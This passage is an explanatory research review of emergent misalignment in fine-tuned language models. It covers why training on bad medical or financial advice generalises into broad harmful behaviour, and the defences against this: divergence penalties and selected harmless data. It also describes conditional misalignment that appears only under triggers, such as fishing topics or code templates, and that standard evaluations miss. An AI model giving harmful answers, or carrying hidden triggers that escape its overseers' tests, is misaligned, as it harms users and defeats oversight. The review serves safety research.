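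Examples of bad medical advice fit at least two rules, a narrow one of giving harmful answers to medical questions and a general one of giving harmful answers to all questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training tends towards the general rule. To obtain the narrow one, they added a penalty to the training loss for any divergence from the original model's answers to non-medical questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere, so the network can express the narrow rule.

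They then compared the two solutions on efficiency, meaning how low the loss on the bad advice gets for a given size of weight change, and on stability, meaning how much the loss rises when random noise disturbs the weights. The general solution did better on both. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the penalty is also a fragile defence, because a little further training without it is enough for the misalignment to spread.

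A made-up model with two weights reproduces these findings. Let g be a weight that affects every answer and n a weight that affects only medical answers:

P(harmful answer to a medical question) = σ(2g + n − 4)

P(harmful answer to any other question) = σ(2g − 4)

At first both weights are zero and 1.8 per cent of answers are harmful. The 2 in front of g means that a small change to the general weight has a large effect, like the code of 2 for red in the sorting example. These three settings all make half of the medical answers harmful:

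| Solution | g | n | Size of the change | Harmful answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely general | 2 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Purely narrow | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.79 | 31% |

With a change of size 2, the general solution reduces the loss on the harmful medical examples to 0.69, while the narrow one is still at 2.13. If noise a tenth as large as each finished solution's weights disturbs it in the worst direction, the general solution's loss rises from 0.69 to 0.94 and the narrow one's rises to 1.24. The narrow solution's loss ends up higher because its weights, and therefore the noise, are twice as large.

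The model also shows why the misalignment returns without the penalty. Strengthening the narrow solution still lowers the loss, but nothing holds g at zero, and every training step on a medical example raises g twice as much as n. If training continues from the narrow solution until 98 per cent of medical answers are harmful, the share of harmful answers elsewhere rises from 1.8 to 31 per cent.

The small model cannot explain the value 2. It assumes that a general change is easy to make. The measurements by Soligo and colleagues support this assumption but don't fully explain why it holds.

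### Looking for a narrow solution by other routes

A different way of training might reach the narrow solution if the usual training path merely misses it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, which sets how large the training steps are at each stage. They trained one model on risky financial advice and looked for a run that had a similar or lower training loss than another but was clearly better aligned on other questions. None of the 29 schedules they tried produced such a run.

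This agrees with the claim that training has a strong preference for the general solution, but it covers one model and one dataset, and no schedule penalised the general solution directly. Adding data works better. Kaczér and colleagues mixed a small amount of harmless material into the bad advice. They selected examples by comparing two losses, one from models that were already misaligned and one from an aligned model:

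score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. High-scoring examples are the ones a generally misaligned model fits badly, so they serve the same purpose as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. The misaligned models used for scoring had learned from other subjects, so the method doesn't need to know the new dataset in advance. The researchers also removed refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot", which had made answers to ordinary questions less coherent.

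These are the shares of harmful answers from a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With a divergence penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The selected examples removed most of the harmful general answers without affecting what the model had learned about medicine. The divergence penalty also suppressed the medical answers, because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the bad advice rather than to other subjects. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern was similar for legal advice, security advice and code.

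### How general is the general solution?

Two studies from the summer of 2026 question the view that a model is either narrowly or generally misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 822 questions that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each question lay from the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to the more distant questions. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order. It was close to zero for the models before fine-tuning.

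This evidence suggests that the misalignment spreads beyond the training data but weakens with distance from it. The pattern may partly arise because open-ended questions, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the three advice datasets. That cannot explain the results for models trained on insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no link between how open-ended a question was and how close it was to the training data.

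The format of the examples also mattered. When the researchers rewrote advice as code that returned the same text, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also tested whether misalignment has one common direction in a model's representations, as earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had suggested. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. Training may therefore find one of several broad solutions, depending on the data.

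In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice produced broad misalignment, as others had reported. Forty examples of safe advice then seemed to remove it, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. This made the safe behaviour look much more stable, but the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They used one base model, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown, but any comparison of how easily a model moves between two solutions has to rule out differences in the training data such as answer length.

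### Misalignment that standard questions miss

A low rate of harmful answers to general questions, like the 1.5 per cent in the medical experiment, may also make a solution look narrower than it is. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

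The harmless recipes ruled out "always give harmful answers", but they contained no fish, so they could not rule out "give harmful answers whenever the sea comes up". That rule covers more than poisoning recipes but less than general misalignment, and it fits every training example.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in training had a similar result. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer inside a code template, the rate was 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. A model trained first on the insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could also pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers when a prompt looked like a coding task.
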